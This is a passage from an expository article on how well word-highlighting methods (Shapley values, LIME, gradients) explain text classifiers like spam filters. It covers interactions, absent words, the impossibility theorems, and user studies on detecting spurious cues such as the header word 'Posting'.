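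KernelSHAP has the best record with planted words, but only in Delaunay's tests, which didn't include gradient methods. Bastings and colleagues didn't test Shapley values at all. Kamp and colleagues used a related Shapley method. For ModernBERT, when the text contained causal expressions, that method had the strongest preference for sentence position of all six methods, while LIME had almost none. Gradient size is the obvious choice for finding a strong cue in BERT, but it can't be recommended in general because of the LSTM results.

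LIME is the only method that all three studies tested. It was never the worst choice for BERT or the LSTM, and its bias toward words in certain positions was mostly mild. However, when any one of three words was enough for the classifier's decision, LIME missed many of them. Someone who can't test the methods before choosing could reasonably start with LIME or KernelSHAP and use many altered versions of the text. Running both would be sensible for messages that repeat the same kind of evidence, as spam often does.

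Retraining the same network can change how well the highlighted words match what it relied on. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a network called LegalBERT to recognize which human rights an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights said a state had violated. They then trained it again with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The retrained network classified cases equally well, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations, which are based on Shapley values, got worse in all five training runs. A control penalty with shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the decline was not related to the stereotypes.

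Sufficiency can't show whether the highlighted words matched the retrained network less well or the network reacted differently to fragments of text. Either way, the change didn't show up in accuracy, so the highlights need to be tested again even if the network is only retrained.

The most informative test is to plant a cue of the kind you are worried about in a copy of your own training corpus, train the same kind of network on it, and see which highlighting method finds the cue. Bastings and colleagues designed their procedure for this use. The result may still not apply to the network that filters the mail, which may rely on weaker cues that nobody thought to plant.

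## What can a list of words not show?

A highlighting method could pass all of these tests and still leave out much of the reason for a decision. It gives one number for each word in the message, and even exact numbers can't represent a condition or a word that isn't there. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that the scores from the methods they tested don't reveal a classifier's logic or the interactions between words.

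### Negation and word order

Suppose a threat detector gives "I will hurt you" a score of .9 and "I will not hurt you" a score of .1. Without "hurt", the score is .05 whether or not the message contains "not". If only these two words count, their Shapley values in "I will not hurt you" are .45 for "hurt" and −.40 for "not". The −.40 is the average of a .8 drop when "not" negates "hurt" and no change when "hurt" is absent. It does not show that "not" makes any message look less threatening. The detector could still give "You will not see me coming, and I will hurt you" a score of .9.

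A score for the pair would show the condition. The usual measure of interaction compares the joint effect of two words with the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = *v*(both words) − *v*("hurt" only) − *v*("not" only) + *v*(neither)

Here the interaction is .1 − .9 − .05 + .05 = −.8. It also distinguishes classifiers A and B in the deletion examples, where the interaction of "free" and "prize" is +.7 under A and −.7 under B.

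Shapley values can't make this distinction, and a formula in *ProxySPEX* (2025) shows why. You can write the score of any shortened message as a sum with one term *F*(*S*) for each group of words *S*. The term counts as positive if an even number of the words in *S* are present, and as negative if the number is odd. The Shapley value of word *i* is then

φᵢ = −2 Σ *F*(*S*)/|*S*|

where the sum covers only the groups that contain word *i* and have an odd number of words. A pair has an even number, so its term drops out. Apart from a constant, A and B differ only in the sign of that term.

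Pair scores take much more computation than word scores. A message with 200 distinct words has 200 word scores but 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. If each run of the classifier takes a hundredth of a second, testing every deletion of one or two words takes over three minutes, and testing every group of three takes more than three and a half hours. *SPEX* (2025) scores groups of interacting words in language models. It looks for a sparse set of interactions, so it is designed for cases where only a small share of the possible groups matter. *ProxySPEX* is a follow-up meant to need fewer runs. If a decision depends on thousands of small combinations, a sparse search will miss most of them. Interactions are also harder to display than word scores, because colouring two words doesn't show that they belong together.

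Even a pair score doesn't show word order. In the ordered-pair test by Bastings and colleagues, ranking tokens by gradient size put both planted tokens at the top for BERT almost every time. The label depended on their order, though, so the highlights marked the same two tokens in texts with opposite labels. A reader would have to compare several texts to notice that the order differed, and Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

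Research on film reviews found that BERT learned to ignore most of a review's text if it contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". All four of those words also occur in "Only 3 of us lasted 10 minutes before we walked out", which contains no rating. Scoring whole phrases helps distinguish the two. A text of 200 words has only 594 phrases of two, three or four neighbouring words, so testing them all takes little compute. But phrase scores miss the combined effect of words that are far apart.

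A developer can also make phrases part of the classifier's input. The spam and phishing classifiers in *X-MAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 7,000 word features and 3,000 phrase features. Each phrase then has its own score without extra runs for groups of words, but the developer has to choose the phrases before training.

### Words that weren't there

Banks usually greet customers by name, so a phishing detector might learn to treat a missing name as a sign of phishing in messages that appear to come from a bank. In "Dear customer, please confirm your details", highlighting can mark "customer" and "confirm" but not the missing name.

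Graham's filter didn't have this problem because it counted only tokens that were present. Other classifiers also use the absence of words. Martens and Provost point out that a decision tree can branch on the absence of a word, so the path to its decision may include words that the document doesn't contain.

Absent words can have a large effect. Suppose a word occurs in 20 per cent of legitimate messages and 1 per cent of spam. Its absence multiplies the odds of spam by .99/.80, which adds .21 to the log-odds. If ten such words are missing and occur independently, they add 2.13. That is almost the 2.20 a message needed to reach the threshold in Graham's filter, and none of it comes from words in the message.

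Some methods do give absent words a score. For example, Shapley values can compare a message with the average training message instead of an empty one. If the features of a linear rule are independent, the score of word *j* is then *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − average *x*ⱼ). A word with weight −2 and average value .3 scores +.6 when it is missing. A program could list such words beside the message, but it would have to leave most of them out because nearly the whole vocabulary is absent from any short text.

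Testing absent words directly takes many runs of the classifier. For the "welcome" page in Martens and Provost's study, deleting each word once takes 36 runs, while adding each missing word from the vocabulary once takes 73,694. In a neural network, the result can also depend on where the word is inserted. Testing a few words that someone has reason to suspect, such as the recipient's name, is more practical.

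Missing words matter most when people ask why a classifier did not flag a page. Martens and Provost write that the reason is often that the page contained none of the many combinations of words that would have led the model to flag it. Sometimes no word on the page has any weight in the model. They suggest telling the developer this, because it shows that the model's vocabulary is too small. They call this a hyper-explanation, since it explains why there is no ordinary explanation.

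### Evidence outside the words

Suppose a mail filter flags any message that scores above 2. It receives the message "Here is the invoice we discussed" from an address that has never written to the recipient. The message contains a link that displays one web address and opens another. The sender's history and the link add 3.0 to the score, and the word "invoice" adds 0.3. If the highlighting program uses its darkest colour for the highest-scoring word, "invoice" will look decisive even though the filter would flag the message without it.

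The classifiers of Zhang and colleagues used words, phrases and 17 structural features, including the number of characters, words and digits, and the average word length. Structural features can have their own attribution scores, but you can't assign those scores to particular words. They can also distort the scores of words. If the program recalculates them after each deletion, deleting "congratulations" also makes the message 15 characters shorter, so the change in the classifier's score includes the effect of length.

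When the features have names, the program can easily list "new sender" and "mismatched link" beside the message with their scores. This is harder with a network that processes an image of the whole page, because no input corresponds to "mismatched link".

Labels can also depend on evidence outside the words. Martens and Provost's classifiers used only text, not links, metadata or images, so a list of words could cover their entire input. But the people who labelled the pages may have seen the pictures. If they labelled a page with harmless text as adult because of its pictures, the classifier would learn to associate harmless words with adult content, and highlighting those words would not show the reason for the label.

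### Three hundred weak words

A long message can contain plenty of evidence without any single important word. Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word and flags any message that totals more than 2.5. In one message, five words add 0.4 each and 300 others add 0.01 each. The five words contribute 2.0, which is too little to flag the message, and the others contribute 3.0. Highlighting the top five words would show the source of only 40 per cent of the total score.

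If the sender deletes all five words, the message still scores 3.0 and the classifier still flags it. The five words alone score 2.0, which isn't enough to flag the message. To get it through, the sender would have to delete the five words and 50 of the weak ones. Any 50 would work, so there is no reason to highlight one weak word and not another.

Martens and Provost found pages like this, including one for which the search found no explanation with fewer than 40 words, because so many words each provided a little evidence. They suggest showing the best partial explanation in such cases, which is reasonable as long as readers know it is partial.

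The easiest improvement is to print how much of the total score comes from the highlighted words, such as "these five words account for 2.0 of 5.0". This takes no extra computation for an additive classifier. It also works for other classifiers if the highlights use Shapley values, which add up to a known total. Grouping related words helps too. If 120 of the weak words concern parcel deliveries, together they add 1.2, three times as much as any highlighted word. But someone has to choose the groups, and a different grouping would make a different subject look important.

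### From one message to the next

A word highlighted in one message may have a different effect in the next, depending on the classifier. In Graham's filter, "madam" adds 4.60 whenever it is among the fifteen words, but in the threat detector the effect of "not" changes from one message to the next.

Even when the weights are fixed, the next message may contain different words. Martens and Provost collected up to ten explanations for each of 100 pages that their linear classifier had flagged as adult, and the explanations contained 810 different words. One page's explanations were in Spanish. A list of the words with the highest weights needed more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages. "Porn" came after more than 700 other words on that list, and "xxx" after more than 10,000.

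Martens and Provost also tried to summarize the classifier as a decision tree. The tree had 327 nodes, too many to read comfortably, and it classified 13 per cent of pages differently from the classifier. Pooling the explanations worked better. They counted how often each word occurred in the explanations, and the most frequent words were "adult", "age", "enter", "site" and "sex". This list explained more pages than lists of the same length based on weights. But they tested it on the same 100 pages the words came from, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

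Zhang and colleagues summarized Shapley-based scores for a collection of text messages and another of phishing emails. They kept the 200 highest-ranked features for each class, sorted them into ten topics and added up the scores within each topic. They calculated the average mix of topics for correctly flagged messages and measured how far each message's mix differed from that average, with 0 meaning no difference. For text messages and one type of linear classifier, the average difference was .21 for correctly flagged messages and .55 for false alarms.

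The summary can help an administrator find flagged messages that deserve a second look. It was less useful for finding spam that the classifier had let through. Methods based on the classifier's confidence generally did better at that, perhaps because missed spam often contains no clear pattern of spam words. The test collections included messages that a language model had added to balance the classes, so the results may differ for real mail.

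Such a summary requires scores for many messages, and Zhang and colleagues also needed correct labels to build their profiles. It also leaves out detail. Each feature belongs to only one topic, and a summary with 200 of about 10,000 features can miss a rare word that decided a particular case.

### Where a word got its weight

Two words can have the same score for very different reasons. In Graham's filter, a word that never occurred in legitimate mail had a spam probability of .99 whether it had occurred in 500 unrelated spams or 20 times in copies of one scam. A highlight would give both words the same colour, although the word from the 500 unrelated spams is much more likely to be a good sign of spam in next month's mail.

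If a filter only counts words, you can look up the messages that contained them. For other classifiers, Martens and Provost suggest showing the most similar training example with the same class. They tried this on a page that their classifier had wrongly flagged as adult because of the words "welcome", "searches", "jpg", "investments", "index", "fund" and "domain". The most similar page shared 44 of its 57 words and was also labelled adult. Martens and Provost thought that the people labelling the pages might not have examined the whole site, that it might have had adult images, or that the label might be wrong. The list of seven words did not reveal the similar page or the possible problems with its label.

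A similar example may not be the one that gave the words their weight. A direct way to check is to remove one training message, retrain the classifier and see how the decision changes. Testing every message in a corpus the size of Graham's would take about 8,000 training runs, which is quick for a word counter but impractical for a large network. Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Bastings and colleagues cite a 2020 study of influence functions when they note that word highlights, unlike methods that trace training data, may not be enough to find cues more complicated than particular words.

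Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs went further and built the tracing into a language model, Steerling-8B. For any group of tokens the model produces, it identifies relevant input tokens, concepts and training data. To do this, they compiled more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them and trained the model from scratch. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developers' own claims, and the model generates text rather than filtering spam. They describe the tracing as retrieving similar training data, so it may not identify the examples that caused an output.

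### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Even if a word's score is exact, you may not be able to use it to predict what would happen if you changed the word. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for methods with two properties that many people regard as strengths. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

- **Completeness.** The attribution scores add up to the classifier's score for the message minus its average score for the baseline.
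- **Linearity.** If the classifier adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature gets the same attribution score as it would if its function were the whole classifier.

A small invented example shows the problem. Classifiers C and D consider only how often the word "free" occurs in a message.

| Times "free" occurs | Score from C | Score from D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .1 | .1 |
| 2 | .6 | .9 |
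| 3 | .8 | .8 |
| 4 | .9 | .6 |

A message contains "free" three times, and classifiers C and D both give it a score of .8. Both give the baseline, a message without "free", a score of .1. Completeness therefore requires an attribution score of .7 for "free" under both classifiers. But removing one "free" lowers C's score to .6 and raises D's to .9, and a sender who knows only the .7 can't tell which will happen. Adding other words with their own separate functions doesn't help, because linearity still gives "free" .7.

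The theorem generalizes this example under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range you are asking about. Second, the classifier could be any of a rich set of functions, including some that behave in the way you are asking about near the message and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second assumption.

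Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the message is compatible with any attribution score. For every combination of the two, there is a classifier that has both. A score of .7, or of zero, therefore can't show whether a little more of the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. They express this as a limit on two success rates. Suppose you use the attribution score to decide between two possible behaviours of the classifier. If *p* is the lowest chance of a correct answer when the classifier behaves in one way, and *q* is the lowest chance when it behaves in the other, then

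*p* + *q* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = .5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a real classifier may behave more regularly than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average results. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the attribution score had the opposite sign to the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and tested whether attribution scores could predict the effect of small changes to a feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

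None of these experiments used text, and the proof doesn't cover words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be extended to features with more than a few distinct values, which would include word counts. The vectors inside a network vary continuously, but a sender can't change a word's vector by a small amount. Classifiers A and B are better evidence about deleting whole words, because "free" has the same Shapley value under both but deleting it changes the score only under A.

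The theorem shows that attribution methods satisfying completeness and linearity can't be used to reliably answer questions about nearby changes to the input. The two requirements are compatible, since Shapley values satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey wrongly describe the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

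*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning they rise and fall together. For example, if "free" and "prize" nearly always occur together in a training corpus, two equally accurate classifiers could rely on different words. A faithful ranking would put "free" first for one and "prize" first for the other, so it wouldn't be stable. Leaving the two words tied would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would no longer be complete, which here means putting every pair in order, not adding up to a total. A computer has checked the proof's logic, but this doesn't show that its assumptions fit a particular spam filter.

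*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with simple functions whose explanation seems clear and builds explanations of more complicated models from them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply without completeness, but the new scores would still need testing to show whether they predict the effect of a change. Readers could also no longer treat the scores as shares of a total.

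### Asking the classifier directly

According to Bilodeau and colleagues, all the common methods still work for linear models, and a gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change to the input of any smooth model. For other questions, they recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the classifier on changed inputs until you have the answer.

They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose you want to know whether changing one feature by up to δ can change the output by more than ε, and the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. If such an effect exists, the chance of finding it with *n* random changes is at least

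1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With δ = .05, ε = .01 and *L* = 1, each trial has a .4 chance of revealing the effect, so five trials find it with a probability of .92. When ten features can change together, reaching a chance above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Deleting whole words is easier, since each word is either there or not. For ten chosen words, 1,024 runs cover every combination of deletions.

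Rewriting a message can show effects that deleting words can't. Comparing the scores of "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you" shows the effect of the negation. Changing "Dear customer" to "Dear Maria" tests whether the missing name mattered, and sending the same text from a familiar address tests whether the sender's history did. These results are exact because they are the classifier's own scores for messages that someone might really send.

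Finding a rewrite that changes the class is harder without knowing what to change. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word message has about 200,000 versions that differ by one word and about 19 billion that differ by two. Most of them are nonsense. A person or a language model can suggest a few sensible versions, but they may miss an important cue if none of their versions changes it. And if a rewrite changes several words at once, it takes further runs to find out which changes mattered.

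## Can highlights expose a classifier that has learned the wrong cue?

An incomplete highlight can still reveal a serious fault. If a classifier that sorts messages by subject relies on a word unrelated to the subject, seeing that word highlighted may be enough to make a developer suspicious. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism.

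### "Posting", "Host" and "Re"

The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from internet discussion groups that researchers often use to test text classifiers. The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the posts it hadn't seen in training, and most developers would have trusted it for that reason. But when Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain one of its decisions, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion or atheism.

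"Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of atheism will therefore almost always be right when the word appears. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the word predicted the class there too, and the accuracy test couldn't reveal the problem. "Posting" can't account for all of the 94 per cent accuracy, because most posts didn't contain it. Even with the headers removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often, which would be just as useless elsewhere.

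To test the classifier outside its original dataset, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject, so that guessing would be right half the time. They also trained a second classifier after manually removing many words that wouldn't generalize.

| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse classifier. The bad cues probably don't explain all of the original classifier's fall to 57.3 per cent accuracy, since web pages also differ from newsgroup posts in style and vocabulary, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 percentage points.

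According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that wouldn't generalize. They also cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this collection and still missed the problem. That isn't surprising, because the header words mostly led to correct answers, which a list of mistakes leaves out.

### Crowd workers choose a classifier and repair one

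Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people who weren't experts in machine learning could spot the problem from highlights. They hired workers who knew the basics of religion through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker looked at six posts, with up to six words highlighted for each of the two classifiers, and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world.

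The experiment compared two ways of choosing the words and two ways of choosing the posts, with 100 people for each of the four combinations. The words came either from LIME or from a greedy search like Martens and Provost's, which removes the most influential words until the class changes. The posts were either random or the result of a procedure called submodular pick. This procedure first gives every word an overall importance

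*I*ⱼ = √(Σ |*W*ᵢⱼ|)

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the attribution score of word *j* in post *i*, and the sum covers all the posts. It then adds one post at a time, always taking the one whose highlighted words add the most importance not yet covered. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2 and "church" 1, and the first post shows "Posting" and "Host". Another post with the same two words adds nothing, so the procedure prefers one that shows "church".

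Workers were good at identifying the better classifier with all four combinations of explanation method and post selection. They did better with LIME than with the greedy search, and much better with submodular pick than with random posts. But the task was easier than a developer's usual one. The workers knew they had to choose between two classifiers, and they could compare one that the researchers had already cleaned with one that they hadn't. A developer normally has one classifier and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

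In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each person saw ten posts with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers then deleted those words and retrained the classifier. In the first round, ten people each produced one classifier. In the second, five people worked on each of those, producing 50 classifiers, and in the third, five people worked on each of the 50, producing 250.

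Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. With submodular pick, workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 for random posts, and their classifiers improved more. Of the 200 words, 174 were selected by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

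Everyone in this experiment saw LIME's highlights, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with a plain list of the most common words in the posts. The larger limitation is that the cues, such as "Posting" and "Host", were whole words that anyone can tell aren't about religion. The workers couldn't have repaired a classifier that relied on the length of a post, because they would have had no word to mark.

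Ribeiro and colleagues also ran simulations in which classifiers could learn ten artificial features that were related to the class in the training data but not in the test data. LIME helped simulated users choose the better of two classifiers. But the simulation assumed that users would recognize every artificial feature as untrustworthy, which real people may fail to do.

In their most famous test, which used photographs, they deliberately trained a classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its decisions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without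 explanations, and snow was easy to guess, since nearly half the students had already thought of it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the wrong cue might be. They planted three cues in images: a small text tag, stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group, so that a network could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones.

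In the user study, 200 participants judged a classifier of dog breeds. The researchers warned one group about possible bad cues but not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in a control condition, only the classifier's predictions. The first kind, SmoothGrad, produces a highlight by averaging gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image. The second, TCAV, measures how much the classifier depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third showed the training images that most influenced the decision. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings.

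| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad highlight | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who had no warning and no explanation rated the faulty classifier as highly as the sound one. When people had highlights but no warning, the faulty classifier's median rating was one point lower, at 3, which is lukewarm but not a rejection. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. This seems right if the purpose is to keep a faulty classifier out of use, though the lower rating suggests highlights made people somewhat more cautious. Adding a warning to the highlights didn't lower the rating any further. Only people who had both a warning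 and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the concept to test.

The highlights marked some kinds of cue much better than others. Adebayo and colleagues compared the highlights from four gradient-based methods with an ideal highlight that marked only the planted cue, using a visual similarity measure that gives identical pictures a score of 1. For hand X-rays, the similarity was .65 to .81 when the cue was the tag, but only .13 to .21 when it was the blurred background.

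The highlights also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on images and gave them to classifiers that didn't rely on it, the highlights still resembled the ideal highlight for one that did. The similarity ranged from .41 to .81 across three tasks. A highlighted tag was therefore a reason to investigate, but it didn't prove that the classifier used the tag.

Only part of this carries over to text. The similarity scores compare pictures, so they don't measure how often a text highlight would miss a cue or raise a false alarm. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. A header word such as "Posting" is like the hospital tag, and may be even easier to judge, since readers can compare its meaning with the subject. But text also has cues that resemble the blur, such as message length, a missing greeting or a slight excess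 of many common words. People should have much the same difficulty with text as with pictures, because someone who isn't looking for a particular cue has to notice it and also realize that it shouldn't matter.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It holds that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown bad cues, and it proposes a way to compare how well methods of all types do this. A good score would be encouraging, but researchers would still have to test whether people notice what the method marks.

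### Correcting a mail sorter through its keywords

People can spot a wrong cue more easily when they already know that a decision is wrong. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues studied this in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007), using 122 e-mails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Thirteen students without a background in computer science first read 40 sorted messages to learn what belonged in each folder. They then looked at printouts of other messages, which showed the folder a program had chosen and an explanation of the choice, and said or wrote how the program should improve.

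The students saw three kinds of explanation for 15 minutes each. One gave the rule used to choose the folder, and another showed a similar message from the training data. The keyword explanation listed up to five words that counted most towards the chosen folder and up to five that counted most against it. These words came from a naive Bayes classifier, the same family as Graham's spam filter, so they were part of the calculation.

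The students disagreed with the program on 28 per cent of the messages. Judged by the employee's own filing, they were right on 22 per cent and wrong on 6 per cent. After their corrections, accuracy was 71 to 72 per cent with each of the three kinds of explanation. On their own, over the whole set of messages, the naive Bayes classifier had scored 60 per cent and the rule-learning program 75 per cent. The corrections improved the weaker program but may not have helped the stronger one, although the figures may not be strictly comparable because the students didn't necessarily see every message.

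Stumpf and colleagues counted 331 suggestions and complaints about how the programs worked.

| Type of suggestion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words | 175 | File messages with "changes" and "policy" under Enron News |
| Change a word's weight | 39 | Count "include" for the folder instead of against it |
| Read the text differently | 34 | Treat forms of the same word as one |
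| Combine words | 17 | Recognize a first and last name together |
| Use relationships | 14 | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other | 52 | Allow rules that contain "not" |

More than two thirds of the suggestions about weights came in response to keyword explanations, so people's corrections partly depended on what they were shown. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing learning methods could use roughly half of all the suggestions. Some of the others relied on facts that a list of keywords would not contain. For example, one student wanted a message filed under Enron News because its sender was the company's chairman.

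One student objected that "points" was the only keyword that two supposedly similar messages shared. The classifier had used all the words in the messages, but the explanation had marked only the shared words with the highest weights. A developer who took the complaint at face value would have tried to fix the classifier instead of the display.

The study also suggests that faults become harder to find as classifiers get better, though thirteen people are too few to settle this. With the rule explanations, some students got through fewer messages when the program was more accurate, and Stumpf and colleagues thought the remaining mistakes might have been harder to spot.

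*Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) followed this study with two experiments on building such feedback into learning programs. Kulesza and others went further in 2015 with EluciDebug, which Ribeiro and colleagues describe as a complete system for involving people in correcting a text classifier. EluciDebug also used naive Bayes, whose word weights a program can change directly. A neural network usually has no single weight for a word, so a developer has to remove the word from the training data or add examples in which it doesn't predict the class.

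### Searching thousands of highlights for suspect words

When a training corpus has too many highlights for a person to read, a program can collect them and list the words that look suspicious. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, did this for BERT classifiers that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. In their example, a classifier has learned to treat "Spielberg" as praise because the name appeared mostly in good reviews, so it misreads a review that says he disappointed this time.

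The search has three steps.

1. Average each word's attention weight over all the reviews, taking account of how confident the classifier was and marking down rare words. The words with the highest averages are the important ones.
2. Repeat this on reviews of something else and keep the words that matter in only one collection. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only for films.
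3. Replace each remaining word with others of similar meaning. If this makes the classifier much less accurate, the word stays on the list.

The third step is needed because some words, such as "delicious" for restaurants, are good evidence in only one field. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list.

Three crowd workers then checked each word by reading sentences that contained it and saying whether it determined the sentiment. If it didn't, it counted as a shortcut. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that passed this check after each step.

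| Reviews | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | .02 | .04 | .32 |
| Restaurants | .18 | .30 | .56 |
| Kitchen products | .78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For kitchen products, the list was full of brand names such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex". For films, two thirds of the final list were still false alarms. These figures also don't show how much the classifier relied on the words. The workers judged only whether a word ought to matter. The evidence that it did matter came from the replacement test and from attention weights, which are a weak guide.

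Wang and colleagues also tried a case where the bad cues were known. A network had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the data had so few female surgeons and male physicians that the network would be likely to rely on gender. The search ranked 9 of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "mr", in its top 50, including 6 in its top 10. The people running the search didn't have to name those words in advance, but they would still have had to recognize them on the list.

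Removing the suspect words did not help much. When Wang and colleagues trained classifiers without the words and tested them on reviews of other things, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. For the biographies, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5 to 92.4 per cent, while accuracy for men fell by less than a point.

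### Predicting which spam decisions are wrong

The topic summaries that Zhang and colleagues' X-MAP system builds from word scores can also help predict individual mistakes in spam and phishing detection. The classifier is more likely to be wrong about a message whose mix of topics is far from the average for correct decisions of the same kind.

The distance between two mixes *p* and *q* is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

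JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*ₜ log₂(*p*ₜ/*m*ₜ) + ½ Σ *q*ₜ log₂(*q*ₜ/*m*ₜ)

where *m* is the average of the two mixes and each sum covers all the topics *t*. Suppose that prize words contribute 80 per cent of the total in correctly flagged spam and delivery words the other 20 per cent. A message with a 70–30 mix is at a distance of about .01, while one with a 10–90 mix is at a distance of about .40 and deserves a second look.

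The best result was for messages that a logistic regression classifier had flagged as spam. In about 98 per cent of pairs of one false alarm and one correctly flagged message, a version of X-MAP that takes account of similar topics gave the false alarm a higher distance. To catch 95 per cent of the false alarms, an administrator would have had to recheck 9 per cent of the correctly flagged messages. Methods based on the classifier's confidence did worse.

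Zhang and colleagues also used X-MAP to sort decisions that a confidence check had set aside as doubtful. For logistic regression, their figures imply that the check had set aside 957 correct decisions and 506 wrong ones. X-MAP restored 903 of the correct ones (94 per cent) and 78 of the wrong ones (15 per cent). With a naive Bayes classifier, it restored up to 97 per cent of the correct decisions. But the settings that achieved this also restored between 51 and 68 per cent of the wrong ones, so the higher recovery rate is a poor reason to prefer the naive Bayes version.

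X-MAP would probably not have found the fault in the newsgroup classifier. Nearly all the decisions that relied on "Posting" matched the labels, so they would have helped define the normal mix. A post classified by its actual arguments about religion might even have looked unusual. Comparing decisions with one another reveals exceptions, but not a bad cue that the classifier uses all the time. Zhang and colleagues also leave it to future work to test whether security analysts find the topics useful.

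### What a suspicious highlight proves, and what a clean one doesn't

A highlight is good evidence of a fault when it marks a word that clearly shouldn't matter and a further test confirms that the word affects the prediction. An odd-looking word isn't enough, because it may be a valid cue, as "welcome" was for adult web pages. The method may also have marked the wrong word, as it sometimes did in the tests with planted shortcuts.

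One simple further test is to add the suspected cue to inputs that the classifier has put in other classes and count how many switch to the class linked with the cue. Adebayo and colleagues did this with images to measure how much their networks relied on a cue. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did for any cue. A developer could test a text classifier the same way by adding "Posting" to a hundred posts that it had assigned to Christianity. Counting how often the word occurs in each class of the training corpus would then show where the classifier could have learned it. In the newsgroup case, the count was so lopsided that it left little doubt.

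A clean highlight, in which every marked word looks reasonable, is much weaker evidence that the classifier is sound. The simplest reason is that a highlight can mark a word only in messages that contain it. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, so there is a 23 per cent chance that six posts picked at random all lack it. If a bad cue appears in 5 per cent of messages, ten random messages will all lack it 60 per cent of the time. For a cue in 1 per cent of messages, you would have to read 299 highlighted messages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

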